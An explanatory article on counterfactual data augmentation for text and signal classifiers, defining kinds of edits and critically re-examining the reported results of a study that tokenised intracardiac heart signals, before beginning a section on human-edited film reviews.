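# Counterfactual data augmentation by token substitution, token addition and label flipping: effects on classifier robustness

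## What is a counterfactual training example, and what is it meant to teach?

In counterfactual data augmentation, researchers take examples from a machine-learning classifier's training set, change one thing about each, and add the altered copies to the data. The original is called the seed example. The copy is called a counterfactual example because it shows what the correct label, or a model's prediction, would be if that one thing were different. The usual aim is robustness, meaning that the classifier stays accurate when its inputs vary in ways that should not matter, or when they come from a new source.

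A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) lists topic classification, sentiment analysis and spam identification among the typical tasks for text. In sentiment analysis, for example, the correct label for the invented film review "A dull horror film with a wasted cast" is "negative".

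The model processes this line as a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. For other data, a token may be a small patch of an image or one reading of a signal rounded to one of a fixed set of levels. Han, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of Intracardiac Electrograms Through Textual Representations*, converted electrical recordings from inside the heart into tokens by rounding the readings to 250 levels.

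Developers usually build a text classifier by taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and finetuning it, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of the task. For an input x with label y, the model outputs a probability p(y | x), and finetuning adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss −log p(y | x), summed over the training examples. The loss is small when the model gives the listed label a high probability, regardless of which words in the input produced that probability.

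"Dull" and "wasted" make the review negative. But if most horror films in the training set got bad reviews, "horror" also predicts the label, and the model will learn to rely on it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found that simple classifiers trained on film reviews treated "horror" as strong evidence of a negative verdict and "romantic" as strong evidence of a positive one. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, call properties like "dull" robust features, because their statistical relation to the label stays the same in new data, and properties like "horror" spurious features, because their relation to the label may change.

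Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, explain that a spurious feature arises when an outside factor is related to both the input and the label, and its link to the label need not hold elsewhere. They imagine a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from patient records at several hospitals. One hospital sees more of the disease and also begins its records with its own boilerplate. The boilerplate therefore predicts the disease, but this stops working when the classifier is used at a hospital with a different house style. The line between spurious and non-spurious features is not perfectly sharp. "Boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but Feder and colleagues do not call it spurious, because the word bears directly on the reviewer's verdict. A strict reading of Joshi and He's definition would classify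 it as spurious.

### One review, four versions

Four altered versions of the film review differ in two respects: whether the input changed, and whether the correct label changed.

| Version | Text | Label in the training data | Input changed? | Correct label changed? | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed example | A dull horror film with a wasted cast. | Negative | – | – | – |
| Word swap | A dull romantic film with a wasted cast. | Negative | Yes | No | Ignore this |
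| Added phrase | A dull horror film with a wasted cast. I saw it on a Tuesday. | Negative | Yes | No | Ignore this |
| Label-changing edit | A gripping horror film with a superb cast. | Positive | Yes | Yes | Attend to this |
| Flipped label | A dull horror film with a wasted cast. | Positive | No | No | A false association |

Suppose a training set holds 100 reviews of horror films, 80 of them negative, and 100 reviews of romantic films, 20 of them negative. The word "horror" then predicts a negative label. If we copy every review, swap the genre word in the copies, keep the labels, and add the copies to the training set, "horror" occurs in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews and no longer predicts the label.

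Label-changing edits can reach the same balance. Reversing the verdict of every horror review adds 80 positive copies of the negative reviews and 20 negative copies of the positive ones, which makes 100 of each. Unlike in the genre swap, the seed and its copy have opposite labels. They differ only in that one has "dull" and "wasted" where the other has "gripping" and "superb", so a classifier can separate them only by those words. Joshi and He prove a version of this for a simple linear model: if the edits shift all the robust features and none of the spurious ones, training gives the spurious features a weight of exactly zero. Shifting all the robust features is a demanding condition, and much of the later disagreement about the method concerns it.

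An added phrase teaches a classifier what to ignore only if the phrase appears equally often with both labels. If a remark about Tuesday is added only to negative reviews, it becomes a new spurious feature.

Label flipping has a different effect. If every review in the made-up set gets an identical copy with the opposite label, "horror" is again balanced across the two labels, but so is "dull". If p is the probability the model gives to "positive", the loss on each pair is −log p − log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 1/2, so the model does best by treating both labels as equally likely. Flipping a small share of the labels does less damage, but it still weakens the evidence from both robust and spurious features. Machine-learning researchers call such errors label noise.

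An edit can also belong in a different row from the one its maker intended. Bayer and colleagues point out that randomly inserting "not" can invert a sentence's meaning. If the inverted sentence keeps its old label, the result is a false association.

### Conflicting names

Authors use "counterfactual" for different rows of this table. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, proposed counterfactual data augmentation as a remedy for gender bias. They copied sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late", replaced "he" with "she", and kept the label unchanged. Their augmented set is D ∪ {(c(x), y)}, where D is the original data, x is a sentence in it, y is that sentence's label and c is the edit. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses the term in the same way. Kaushik and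 colleagues instead require the label to change, so they asked people to revise each document until a different label fitted it.

"Counterfactual" has another meaning in research on explaining models. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, define a counterfactual example as the smallest change to an input that moves *the model's prediction* to a chosen other class. The correct label may not change with the prediction, because the model may be wrong. When it doesn't, the input fits the description of an adversarial example in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). Han and colleagues use "counterfactual" most broadly, applying it to smoothed signals, added noise tokens, and reversed labels on unchanged signals.

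"Label flipping" is the easier of the two terms to misread. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *FlipDA*, use it for rewriting a text so that another label becomes correct. *iFlip* (2026) reports a "label flipping rate", the share of edits that change a model's prediction. In computer security, label flipping is an attack that corrupts the labels of training data. *SAGE* (2026) contrasts it with clean-label attacks, which tamper with the inputs and leave the labels alone. Han and colleagues also use the term for reversing the label on an unchanged input. Zhou and colleagues found that "label-flipped" data helped on several tasks, but their data consisted of texts rewritten to fit the new labels, not texts with wrong labels.

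From here on, "counterfactual example" is the umbrella term, and narrower terms mark the differences:

- A **label-preserving edit** changes the input and leaves the original label correct.
- A **label-changing edit** changes the input so that another label is correct, and updates the label to match.
- A **label-only flip** reverses the label and leaves the input as it was.

Token substitution and token addition describe only how a text is edited. Replacing "dull" with "tedious" and replacing it with "gripping" both substitute a single word, but only the second changes the label.

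### How to measure the effect

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data. An edited test set consists of altered copies of ordinary test inputs. Out-of-distribution data comes from a different source or has different patterns, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is tested on restaurant reviews.

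Tests on edited inputs come in two forms, which Feder and colleagues call invariance tests and sensitivity tests. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that changes the correct label and checks that the prediction changes to match. Passing only one kind proves little, since a classifier that always answered "negative" would pass every invariance test. Gardner and colleagues propose a stricter score for groups of closely related inputs, which they call contrast sets. A classifier gets credit for a set only if it labels every input in it correctly. With sets of four inputs, a classifier that was right on each input 80% of the time, independently, would get credit for about 41% of the sets.

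A classifier can be much more accurate on ordinary test examples than on edited ones. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies classifiers that judge the opinion a text expresses about each aspect of a product or service. A model trained on the original data scored 87.2% on the ordinary test and 62.8% on counterfactual pairs. Augmentation raised the ordinary score by 1.2 points, to 88.4%, and the counterfactual score by 11.8 points, to 74.6%, a gain that the ordinary test alone would not have shown.

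Some models also fill in missing parts of a signal, and this calls for a measure of distance. The experimenter hides some values, the model guesses them, and the interpolation error says how far off the guesses are. Let M be the set of hidden positions, |M| their number, xᵢ the true value at position i and x̂ᵢ the model's guess. The two common measures are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

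MSE = (1/|M|) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

MAE = (1/|M|) Σ |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ|

Both sums run over the positions in M. *T1* (2026), a paper on filling gaps in time series, computes them only where the experimenters hid a value, not at gaps already in the recordings. Lower is better for both, but large errors affect the MSE more. Four guesses that each miss by 0.3 give an MAE of 0.3 and an MSE of 0.09. Three misses of 0.1 and one of 0.9 give the same MAE, but the MSE rises to 0.21. *HyFAD* (2026) notes that a few large deviations can also dominate the square root of the MSE. Over the same set of values, the MAE can never exceed the square root of the MSE, so if it does in a table, the two were averaged over different values or the table contains an error.

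Here, "interpolation" always means filling in hidden values. In machine learning, the word can also mean that a model fits its training data exactly.

### Two experiments that are easy to confuse

Experimenters can use edited inputs for testing or for finetuning. In the simpler design, they finetune a classifier on ordinary data and test it on edited inputs, which measures how fragile an ordinary classifier is. In the other, they include edited examples in the finetuning data and then test the classifier. Only this second design is counterfactual data augmentation, and only it can show whether the model learned anything from the edits. Han and colleagues ran both experiments on heart signals. Gardner and colleagues built their contrast sets purely for testing.

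A poor result in the first experiment does not predict a good one in the second, because training on the edits may fail to fix the weakness they expose, or may fix it only for that kind of edit. A full comparison therefore needs at least four scores, from testing a model finetuned with the edits and a model finetuned without them on both ordinary and edited inputs. The scores on ordinary inputs show whether, and by how much, training on the edits reduced performance on those inputs.

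Flipping only the labels hardly makes sense as a test-time experiment. The inputs don't change, so a fixed model's predictions don't either, and a good classifier would score badly against the flipped labels. Label flipping is informative when it happens in the training data and the test labels stay correct.

### The size-matched control

Adding edited copies to a training set also makes it larger, and more data often helps a classifier whatever its content. Comparing a model trained on the original examples alone with one trained on the originals plus their edited copies therefore cannot show whether the edits or the extra data caused any improvement. Separating the two effects requires a size-matched control, a model trained on as many examples as the augmented one, all of them unedited.

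Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested counterfactual augmentation on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They finetuned the same pretrained language model on three sets: about 1,700 seed examples, about 8,300 examples made up of those seeds and human-edited copies, and 8,300 ordinary examples. On out-of-distribution data, training on the augmented set gave better results than training on the seeds alone, but no better than training on the ordinary set of equal size. Comparing only the first two sets would have suggested that the edits improved generalization.

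Not every study controls for the amount of training data. *CORE* (2022) does, by adding the same number of ordinary examples from the same domain. *iFlip* and *Macro* (2026), which generates edited texts in several languages, compare their augmented models with models trained only on the original data. A gain in that design is real, but it may come partly from having more data. More data doesn't always help, since in *Macro*, edited copies from one rival method lowered accuracy on both datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%.

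Training sets of the same size can differ in how much they cost to collect. If editing an example takes an annotator as long as producing a new one, the edited copy is worth making only if it teaches the classifier more than the new example would. Khashabi and colleagues, whose work on reading comprehension Huang and colleagues followed up, controlled for both collection cost and the number of examples, and found little benefit from the edits.

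## What happened when all three edits were tried on heart signals as text, images and time series?

Han and colleagues tried token substitution, token addition and label flipping on one task, distinguishing a normal heart rhythm from atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers beat irregularly and often rapidly. They ran each edit with the input as text, as images and as time series, and presented the study at the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning in June 2024.

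The inputs are intracardiac electrograms, recordings of electrical activity from a catheter inside the heart. Han and colleagues recorded two patients at a hospital in Pittsburgh. They recorded the patient with a normal rhythm for 29 seconds at each of 20 catheter positions, and the patient with fibrillation for 30 seconds at each of 45 positions. The catheter has 48 electrodes, and they treated every second from every electrode as a separate example, which gives 29 × 48 × 20 = 27,840 normal examples and 30 × 48 × 45 = 64,800 fibrillation examples.

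### Signal tokens in place of words

In this study, "text" means the heart signal itself, written in a vocabulary of signal levels. The model receives no natural language, such as doctor's notes or descriptions of the signal.

One second of recording holds 1,000 readings. Han and colleagues scale each reading s to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula (s − min)/(max − min), using the minimum and maximum from the same second. They then multiply by 250 and round down to get a level. If the readings in some second run from −2 to 3, a reading of 0.5 scales to 0.5 and becomes level 125. Each level has its own token, which they add to the vocabulary of a pretrained language model. Because each second is scaled separately, the tokens preserve the signal's shape but not its absolute strength.

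The label is also a token, either "normal" or "fibrillation". A full input consists of a start marker, the 1,000 signal tokens, a separator, the label token and a closing separator. Before the input reaches the model, the label token and a random 75% of the signal tokens are replaced by a mask. The model then has to predict the 750 missing readings, which is the interpolation task, and the label, which is the classification task.

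The language models were BigBird and LongFormer, which accept sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, and a version of each further pretrained on two million clinical notes. In the experiments with edits, Han and colleagues used BigBird for text. For images, they converted each signal into pictures with three standard transformations and used ViT, an image classifier that works on patches, again with 75% of the patches masked. For time series, they skipped the rounding and fed the scaled readings to BigBird through a single linear layer. The same group later reused the rounding step in *ECG-Byte* (Han, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a tokenizer for recordings from the body surface.

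### Interpolation against classification

The training loss has two parts. Let M be the set of masked positions, tᵢ the true token at position i, T the masked input and θ the model's parameters. The masked-token loss is

L_MLM = −Σ log P(tᵢ | T; θ), summed over the positions in M.

The classification loss, L_AFib, is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Han and colleagues minimised the unweighted sum of this loss and the masked language modelling loss, L = L_MLM + L_AFib.

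The label is one of the masked tokens, so the first loss already trains the model to classify. Adding the second loss puts more weight on the label. With both losses, all four language models classified better, but three of them were worse at filling in signals.

| Model | Accuracy, L_MLM only | Accuracy, both losses | MSE, L_MLM only | MSE, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
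| LongFormer | 87.7% | 99.5% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Clinical BigBird | 66.6% | 99.0% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Clinical LongFormer | 93.3% | 99.7% | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Han and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable because of the gain in accuracy. It was much better for LongFormer, which gained nearly 12 points of accuracy while its MSE rose by 0.03, than for BigBird, which gained 2.5 points while its MSE almost doubled and its MAE rose from 0.16 to 0.37. BigBird failed at both tasks when trained on the classification loss alone, with an accuracy of 63.0% and an MSE of 36.79.

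The influence of the second loss, L_AFib, depends on whether L_MLM is summed or averaged over the masked positions. A sum would have 751 terms, one of them for the label, so adding L_AFib would only count the label twice. Training software commonly averages instead, which gives L_AFib as much weight as all 751 terms together. The size of the effect on BigBird fits averaging better.

The text experiments below use BigBird with both losses. Its accuracy of 99.2% and MSE of 0.80 on unedited signals are the reference for the text results.

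### The three edits

For token substitution, Han and colleagues replaced the whole signal with its moving average. With a window of three, each reading becomes the mean of itself and its neighbours, so the sequence 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 becomes 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, and the spike flattens into a low plateau. They chose smoothing because they thought the sharp oscillations carry most of the information that a clinician or a model uses to recognise fibrillation.

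This label-preserving edit is unusual because it removes some of the evidence for the label. The label is still true, since the patient's heart was still fibrillating. The equivalent edit to the film review in the previous section would delete "dull" and "wasted" but keep the label "negative". A model trained on such copies has to predict the label from whatever remains, which may be less reliable.

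For token addition, Han and colleagues created 250 new tokens, one for each level, and appended 250 of them to the 1,000 signal tokens. The appended tokens were never masked, and the model did not have to predict anything at their positions. They encode a segment of the same signal, so they repeat a quarter of its readings unmasked, although Han and colleagues describe them as noise. A model that learned to match the new tokens to the original ones could copy some of the masked readings instead of inferring them. The interpolation results give no sign that BigBird did so.

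Label flipping was a label-only flip: they replaced the correct label token with its opposite.

Han and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each edit, comparing a model finetuned only on ordinary signals with one finetuned with a random 25% of each batch edited (two signals in a batch of eight). They tested both models on signals of which 25% were edited. In training, the edited signals replaced originals, so extra data cannot explain a difference between the two models. But they report only one score per model, which combines the results on edited and unedited signals.

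### The results

In each cell of this table, the first number is for the model finetuned without edits and the second for the model finetuned with them.

| Input | Edit | Accuracy (%) | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Substitution | 74.7 → 96.3 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.26 |
| Text | Addition | 77.4 → 99.0 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.19 → 0.34 |
| Text | Label flipping | 91.3 → 93.5 | 0.81 → 0.47 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
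| Image | Substitution | 99.0 → 99.4 | 0.72 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.46 |
| Image | Addition | 73.8 → 99.1 | 1.92 → 1.12 | 1.24 → 0.64 |
| Image | Label flipping | 74.5 → 74.0 | 2.51 → 2.31 | 2.08 → 1.12 |
| Time series | Substitution | 36.4 → 37.1 | 11.96 → 11.63 | 6.34 → 6.40 |
| Time series | Addition | 50.7 → 54.2 | 9.92 → 8.81 | 5.50 → 5.10 |
| Time series | Label flipping | 56.1 → 56.9 | 10.41 → 7.22 | 9.56 → 4.51 |

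Three of the nine accuracy gains are large. Finetuning on smoothed signals and finetuning on signals with added tokens each raised text accuracy by 21.6 points, and finetuning with added tokens raised image accuracy by 25.3. In all three cases, the model was tested on the same kind of edit it was finetuned on, so the gains show that a model can learn to handle a particular distortion. Nobody tested whether finetuning on one edit, such as smoothing, also improves accuracy on another, such as added tokens.

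Smoothing barely lowered the image model's score. The model scored 99.0% on smoothed signals before it had been trained on any, so finetuning could improve it only a little.

Han and colleagues conclude that text is more robust to the edits than the other two forms. The interpolation results in their table support this, although errors on image patches and errors on signal readings may not be on the same scale. The accuracy results do not support it, since after finetuning, images scored 3.1 points higher than text on substitution and 0.1 higher on addition. Text scored higher only on label flipping, and that comparison depends on how Han and colleagues marked the answers.

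### What a score near 75% can mean

Five of the scores for text and images lie between 73.8% and 77.4%, close to the 75% of signals that carried no edit. This does not look like a coincidence, and some arithmetic that Han and colleagues do not do helps to interpret it.

Blended accuracy is 0.75u + 0.25e, where u is a model's accuracy on unedited signals and e is its accuracy on edited ones. If u is 99.2%, the reference score for text, a model that got every edited signal wrong would score 74.4%. The text model without finetuning scored 74.7% on substitution, which implies that it classified about 1% of the smoothed signals correctly. The same calculation gives about 12% for the signals with added tokens.

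Such scores are strange for a choice between two answers. A model that ignored the smoothed signals and always answered "normal" or always answered "fibrillation" would get some of them right. To be wrong 99% of the time, it would have to tell the classes apart almost perfectly and then swap their labels. BigBird, the text model, predicts the label by choosing a token from its entire vocabulary, so an unfamiliar input may have led it to choose a token that is neither label. ViT could not do this if it was an ordinary two-way classifier, yet its 73.8% on added tokens is lower than expected even if it misclassified every signal in the edited quarter.

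The other reading is that the published accuracy covers only edited signals. In that case, an accuracy of 74.7% reflects an ordinary drop, with about one in four smoothed signals misclassified. The interpolation errors give this reading some support. If three quarters of the test signals were unedited and had an MSE of 0.80, the blended MSE would be at least 0.60, even with perfect guesses on the smoothed quarter, but the table lists 0.25. Han and colleagues also tested with a batch size of one and do not explain how they edited 25% of a single-signal batch.

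Finetuning on the edits improved accuracy on smoothed signals under either reading of the scores. If the scores combine edited and unedited signals, it rose from about 1% to about 88%, assuming that accuracy on unedited signals stayed at 99.2%. If they cover only edited signals, it rose from 74.7% to 96.3%.

Label flipping can produce a score of about 75% for a different reason. If a quarter of the test labels are reversed, a model that classifies nearly every signal correctly will score close to 75% against those labels. The image model's scores of 74.5% and 74.0% fit this well, so its failure to improve may mean that it kept giving correct answers and some were counted as wrong.

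No single rule reproduces both the image and the text scores. Since the signals are unchanged, the text model finetuned without edits should score about 99% against correct labels and about 75% against the partly reversed ones. It scored 91.3%, which would require about 8% of the labels to be reversed. Han and colleagues do not state which labels they used for scoring.

The rise from 91.3% to 93.5% is therefore weak evidence that flipped labels help a classifier. Both scores are well below the 99.2% that the same architecture reached when all the labels were correct. A later section covers how wrong labels affect training in general.

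### The time-series models had not learned the task

The time-series scores are the lowest in the table, between 36% and 57%. The effect of the edits on these models is easier to interpret after looking at how the models performed without any edits.

In the first version of the paper, Han and colleagues report that BigBird on time series had a sensitivity of 0, meaning that it identified none of the fibrillation signals. They give its specificity, the share of normal signals that it labelled correctly, as 1.0, evidently meaning 100%. Together, these scores mean that the model labelled every signal as normal. Its accuracy was 63.6%.

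The first version's figures are consistent with each other. The published version gives different figures for sensitivity and specificity, and its results cannot all be right. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. For LongFormer on time series, the published sensitivity is 60.6% and the specificity is 62.0%, but the accuracy is 64.6%.

It also implies that 63.6% of the test signals were normal. The other models' scores allow a check. If π is the share of fibrillation signals in the test set, then

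accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

Clinical BigBird, trained on the masked-token loss alone, had an accuracy of 66.6%, a sensitivity of 12.8% and a specificity of 97.3%. Together, these figures imply that about 36% of the cases were positive. The results for the other three language models trained this way imply 35% or 36%.

In the whole dataset, 70% of the signals show fibrillation, so a model that always answered "fibrillation" would score about 70% on a random sample. On this test set it would score about 36%, and a model that always answered "normal" would score about 64%. Han and colleagues do not say how they split the signals into training and test sets, but the difference between 70% and 36% means they did not simply draw the test set at random.

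With these proportions, several of the time-series scores can be explained by a model that always gives the same answer. Always answering "fibrillation" gives the 36.4% reported for substitution. Always answering "normal", when a quarter of the labels used for scoring are reversed, gives 0.75 × 63.6 + 0.25 × 36.4 = 56.8%, close to the two label-flipping scores of 56.1% and 56.9%. The scores for addition, 50.7% and 54.2%, match neither constant answer but are close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

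These rows therefore don't show whether the edits help with time series, because an edit cannot reduce or restore the accuracy of a classifier that has not learned to recognise fibrillation. They also don't show that the raw signal is a bad input, since two earlier methods that Han and colleagues adapted to their own recordings reached 90.6% and 91.6% without signal tokens. The problem seems to be the particular combination of BigBird and one linear layer. *Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (Han, Duan and colleagues, 2025) later compared the three input forms more carefully on surface recordings.

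Han and colleagues also trained BigBird on text starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones, and it scored 63.6%. They take the benefit of pretraining as a sign that the model applies its knowledge of language to heart signals. A more modest explanation is that pretrained weights are a better starting point for training, whatever the tokens stand for.

### Are smoothed signals simply easier to fill in?

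Finetuning on the edits made text interpolation slightly worse, raising the MSE from 0.25 to 0.29 for substitution and from 0.61 to 0.70 for addition. Han and colleagues write that finetuning with added tokens improved interpolation, which is true for images and time series but not for text, where the MAE also rose, from 0.19 to 0.34.

More surprisingly, BigBird's MSE fell from 0.80 on unedited signals to 0.25 on smoothed signals, which it had never seen in training. Robustness would mean that the error stayed about the same. Such a large drop suggests that the task became easier.

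Smoothing may make masked readings easier to predict for two reasons. Neighbouring readings in a smoothed signal are averages over almost the same values, so each visible reading is a better guide to the masked ones next to it. Smoothing also flattens spikes, which are hard to predict when masked and weigh heavily in a squared error. This fits the results, in which the MSE fell by 69% and the MAE by only 32%. The study didn't test whether drawing straight lines between the visible readings would also give much smaller errors on smoothed signals. If that simple method did too, the improvement would be due to the edit, not the model.

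Label flipping is the only edit for which finetuning improved text interpolation, from 0.81 to 0.47. It leaves the signals unedited, so the 0.81 is close to the reference of 0.80. The 0.47 is close to the 0.44 that BigBird reached when it trained on the masked-token loss alone. Contradictory labels may have made the classification loss less informative, so that it interfered less with learning to fill in the signal. If so, the improvement comes from the trade-off between the two losses, and giving the classification loss a smaller weight would be a more direct way to get it than flipping labels.

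Some of the other errors cannot be correct as printed. All six time-series results break the rule that the MAE cannot exceed the square root of the MSE. For substitution without finetuning, the MAE is 6.34, but the MSE is 11.96, whose square root is 3.46. One image result also breaks the rule. For label flipping without finetuning, the MAE is 2.08, but the MSE is 2.51, whose square root is 1.58. All the text results obey the rule. Averaging the errors signal by signal would not explain the violations, since the rule holds for such averages too.

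Even an MSE of 0.80 is hard to interpret, because Han and colleagues do not give its unit. It cannot be on the 0-to-1 scale they use for making tokens, because the text model without pretraining had an MSE of 5.42 and no squared error on that scale could exceed 1. Before making tokens, they standardised the recordings at each catheter position to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are in those units, guessing the mean for every masked reading would give an MSE of about 1. BigBird's 0.80 would then be only modestly better than guessing the mean, and the time-series models, at 7 to 12, would be far worse.

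### How much could chance explain?

The results table gives one number for each condition, with no repeated runs or margins of error. Differences of about half a point, such as the image model's 99.0% and 99.4% on substitution, may be due to random variation in training. The gains of more than 20 points are less likely to be due to chance, but there are signs that BigBird's results could vary widely from one run to another.

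Han and colleagues varied the number of signal levels and found the following:

| Levels | Accuracy | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.4% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 64.2% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 150 | 68.4% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 75.4% | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 250 | 99.2% | 0.80 | 0.37 |

They conclude that 250 levels are needed to preserve the fine detail. But going from 200 levels to 250 only shrinks each step from 0.5% of the signal's range to 0.4%, which seems too small a change to add 24 points of accuracy and nearly double the MSE. The scores at 50 and 100 levels are about what a model would get by always answering "normal". Training may sometimes settle on that answer and sometimes not, for reasons that have little to do with the number of levels. Repeating the training several times at each setting would show which explanation is right.

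BigBird's reference accuracy of 99.2% is inconsistent with its sensitivity of 96.7% and specificity of 99.8%, which give an accuracy of 98.7% on a test set that is 36% fibrillation. The half-point difference doesn't affect the large gains, but it removes the advantage that Han and colleagues claim over the more usual method of adding a separate classification layer to BigBird, which also scored 98.7%.

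### Which parts of the signal the models used

Accuracy does not reveal which readings a model relies on, so Han and colleagues also calculated attribution scores, using a method called integrated gradients. It compares the actual input x with an empty baseline x′, here a sequence of padding tokens. The score of input feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output. The integral follows the input as it changes gradually from the baseline to the real signal and adds up how strongly the output responds to feature i along the way. A high score means that the feature contributed a lot to the prediction.

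After finetuning without edits, and with only the label masked, the scores peaked where the signal oscillated, which is also where clinicians look. After finetuning with added tokens, the scores stayed concentrated on the oscillating parts and did not move to the appended tokens. One would hope for this from a label-preserving edit, and it is consistent with the 99.0% accuracy.

Finetuning on smoothed signals destroyed the pattern. With only the label masked, the scores were scattered at random over the signal. The model still classified well, but no longer by using the features that a clinician would trust. Han and colleagues suggest that the model had to learn a more general picture of the signal. That may be right, but the result also fits the concern that smoothing deletes the evidence for a label while keeping the label.

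With label flipping alone, the scores peaked in arbitrary places. When most of the signal was also masked, the scores resembled those of the model finetuned without edits, which Han and colleagues interpret as resilience against wrong labels. But the arbitrary peaks suggest that wrong labels had weakened the link between the oscillations and the prediction. All of these findings come from inspecting plots of averaged scores for one model, with no measure of what share of the total score falls on the oscillations.

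Attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives each token when it processes the others, were less informative and hardly changed with finetuning. BigBird attended most to the beginning and end of the sequence, a pattern that Han and colleagues attribute to its pretraining on ordinary text.

### One patient per class

In the main dataset, every normal signal comes from one person and every fibrillation signal from another. A model can therefore score 100% by telling the two people apart, without learning anything about fibrillation.

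*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* explains the danger with an invented example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed predicts the disease poorly here, so a classifier tested on a new person will be right about half the time. But if there are ten recordings of each person and nine of them are in the training data, the classifier can use speed to match the tenth to the right person and assign that person's diagnosis, reaching 100% accuracy. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* calls this identity confounding and proposes a way to measure it in data where each person has only one label.

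Heart signals can identify people. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing (2025)*, a classifier of the same type as ViT matched surface recordings to individuals with an equal error rate of 12.7%, the rate at which false matches and missed matches are equally common.

The usual remedy is to keep all of a patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set. With two patients this is impossible, because holding one out leaves a training set with a single class. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they have only two patients and argue that the variety of catheter positions makes up for it. That variety should help a model handle signals from different parts of the atrium, but it cannot separate the effect of fibrillation from the other differences between the two hearts or the two recording sessions. *Latent Representations of Intracardiac Electrograms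 for Atrial Fibrillation Driver Detection (2025)* draws on a larger collection of 291 patients, although all of them had fibrillation.

The problem affects the results on edits as well as the headline accuracy. If BigBird was recognising a patient, the 96.3% on smoothed signals may mean only that smoothing leaves enough of that patient's distinctive pattern for a model to learn. The scattered attribution scores would also fit this explanation, and none of the nine comparisons can rule it out.

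Han and colleagues also tested their models on other people, but without any edits. They used PhysioNet's *Intracardiac Atrial Fibrillation Database* (2003), which holds recordings from the right atria of eight patients. Models finetuned on the Pittsburgh recordings scored between 73.8% and 81.8% on it, and models finetuned on the database itself scored between 99.7% and 99.9%. Han and colleagues take both results as evidence that the method generalises.

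All eight patients in the database had atrial fibrillation or flutter, a related rhythm disorder, and Han and colleagues don't mention adding any normal signals. A model that always answered "fibrillation" would then be right every time, so a model could get a near-perfect score without any skill. The lower scores are more informative because they suggest that the Pittsburgh models missed between 18% and 26% of the abnormal signals in new patients, compared with at most about 3% on the original test set. Their false alarm rate on new healthy patients is unknown. The main recordings are not public, but Han and colleagues have released their code with instructions for preparing the PhysioNet data, so others could repeat the experiments with edits on those eight patients if they added recordings of normal hearts.

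## Do human edits that change the label make text classifiers more robust?

None of the three edits in the heart-signal study changed which label was correct. Label-changing edits are easier to make in text, because a person can rewrite a negative film review as a positive one. Kaushik and colleagues, who introduced this form of the method in a 2019 paper, paid people to make such edits and trained classifiers on the originals and rewrites together. The classifiers became much more accurate on rewritten reviews and usually somewhat more accurate on reviews from other websites. Results were more mixed on pairs of sentences.

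### Collecting the edits

The editors were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Kaushik and colleagues gave each worker a text and a new label, and asked them to edit the text so that the label described it accurately, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The last condition matters most for what follows, because it keeps a word like "horror" in place when the label changes.

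The reviews came from a public collection of 50,000 IMDb film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth, sampled 2,500 of the rest with equal numbers of each label, and gave each review to two workers to revise. The researchers read the revisions over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one per review. This left 2,440 pairs, of which 1,707 were for training, 245 for choosing settings and 488 for testing.

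They found eight common kinds of edit. Six of them are:

| Kind of edit | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Inserting a modifier | "Atlantis' landscape" | "Atlantis' predictable landscape" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Turning a fact into a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
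| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

Both token substitution and token addition appear here. Inserting "predictable" helps to reverse the verdict while leaving every original word where it was.

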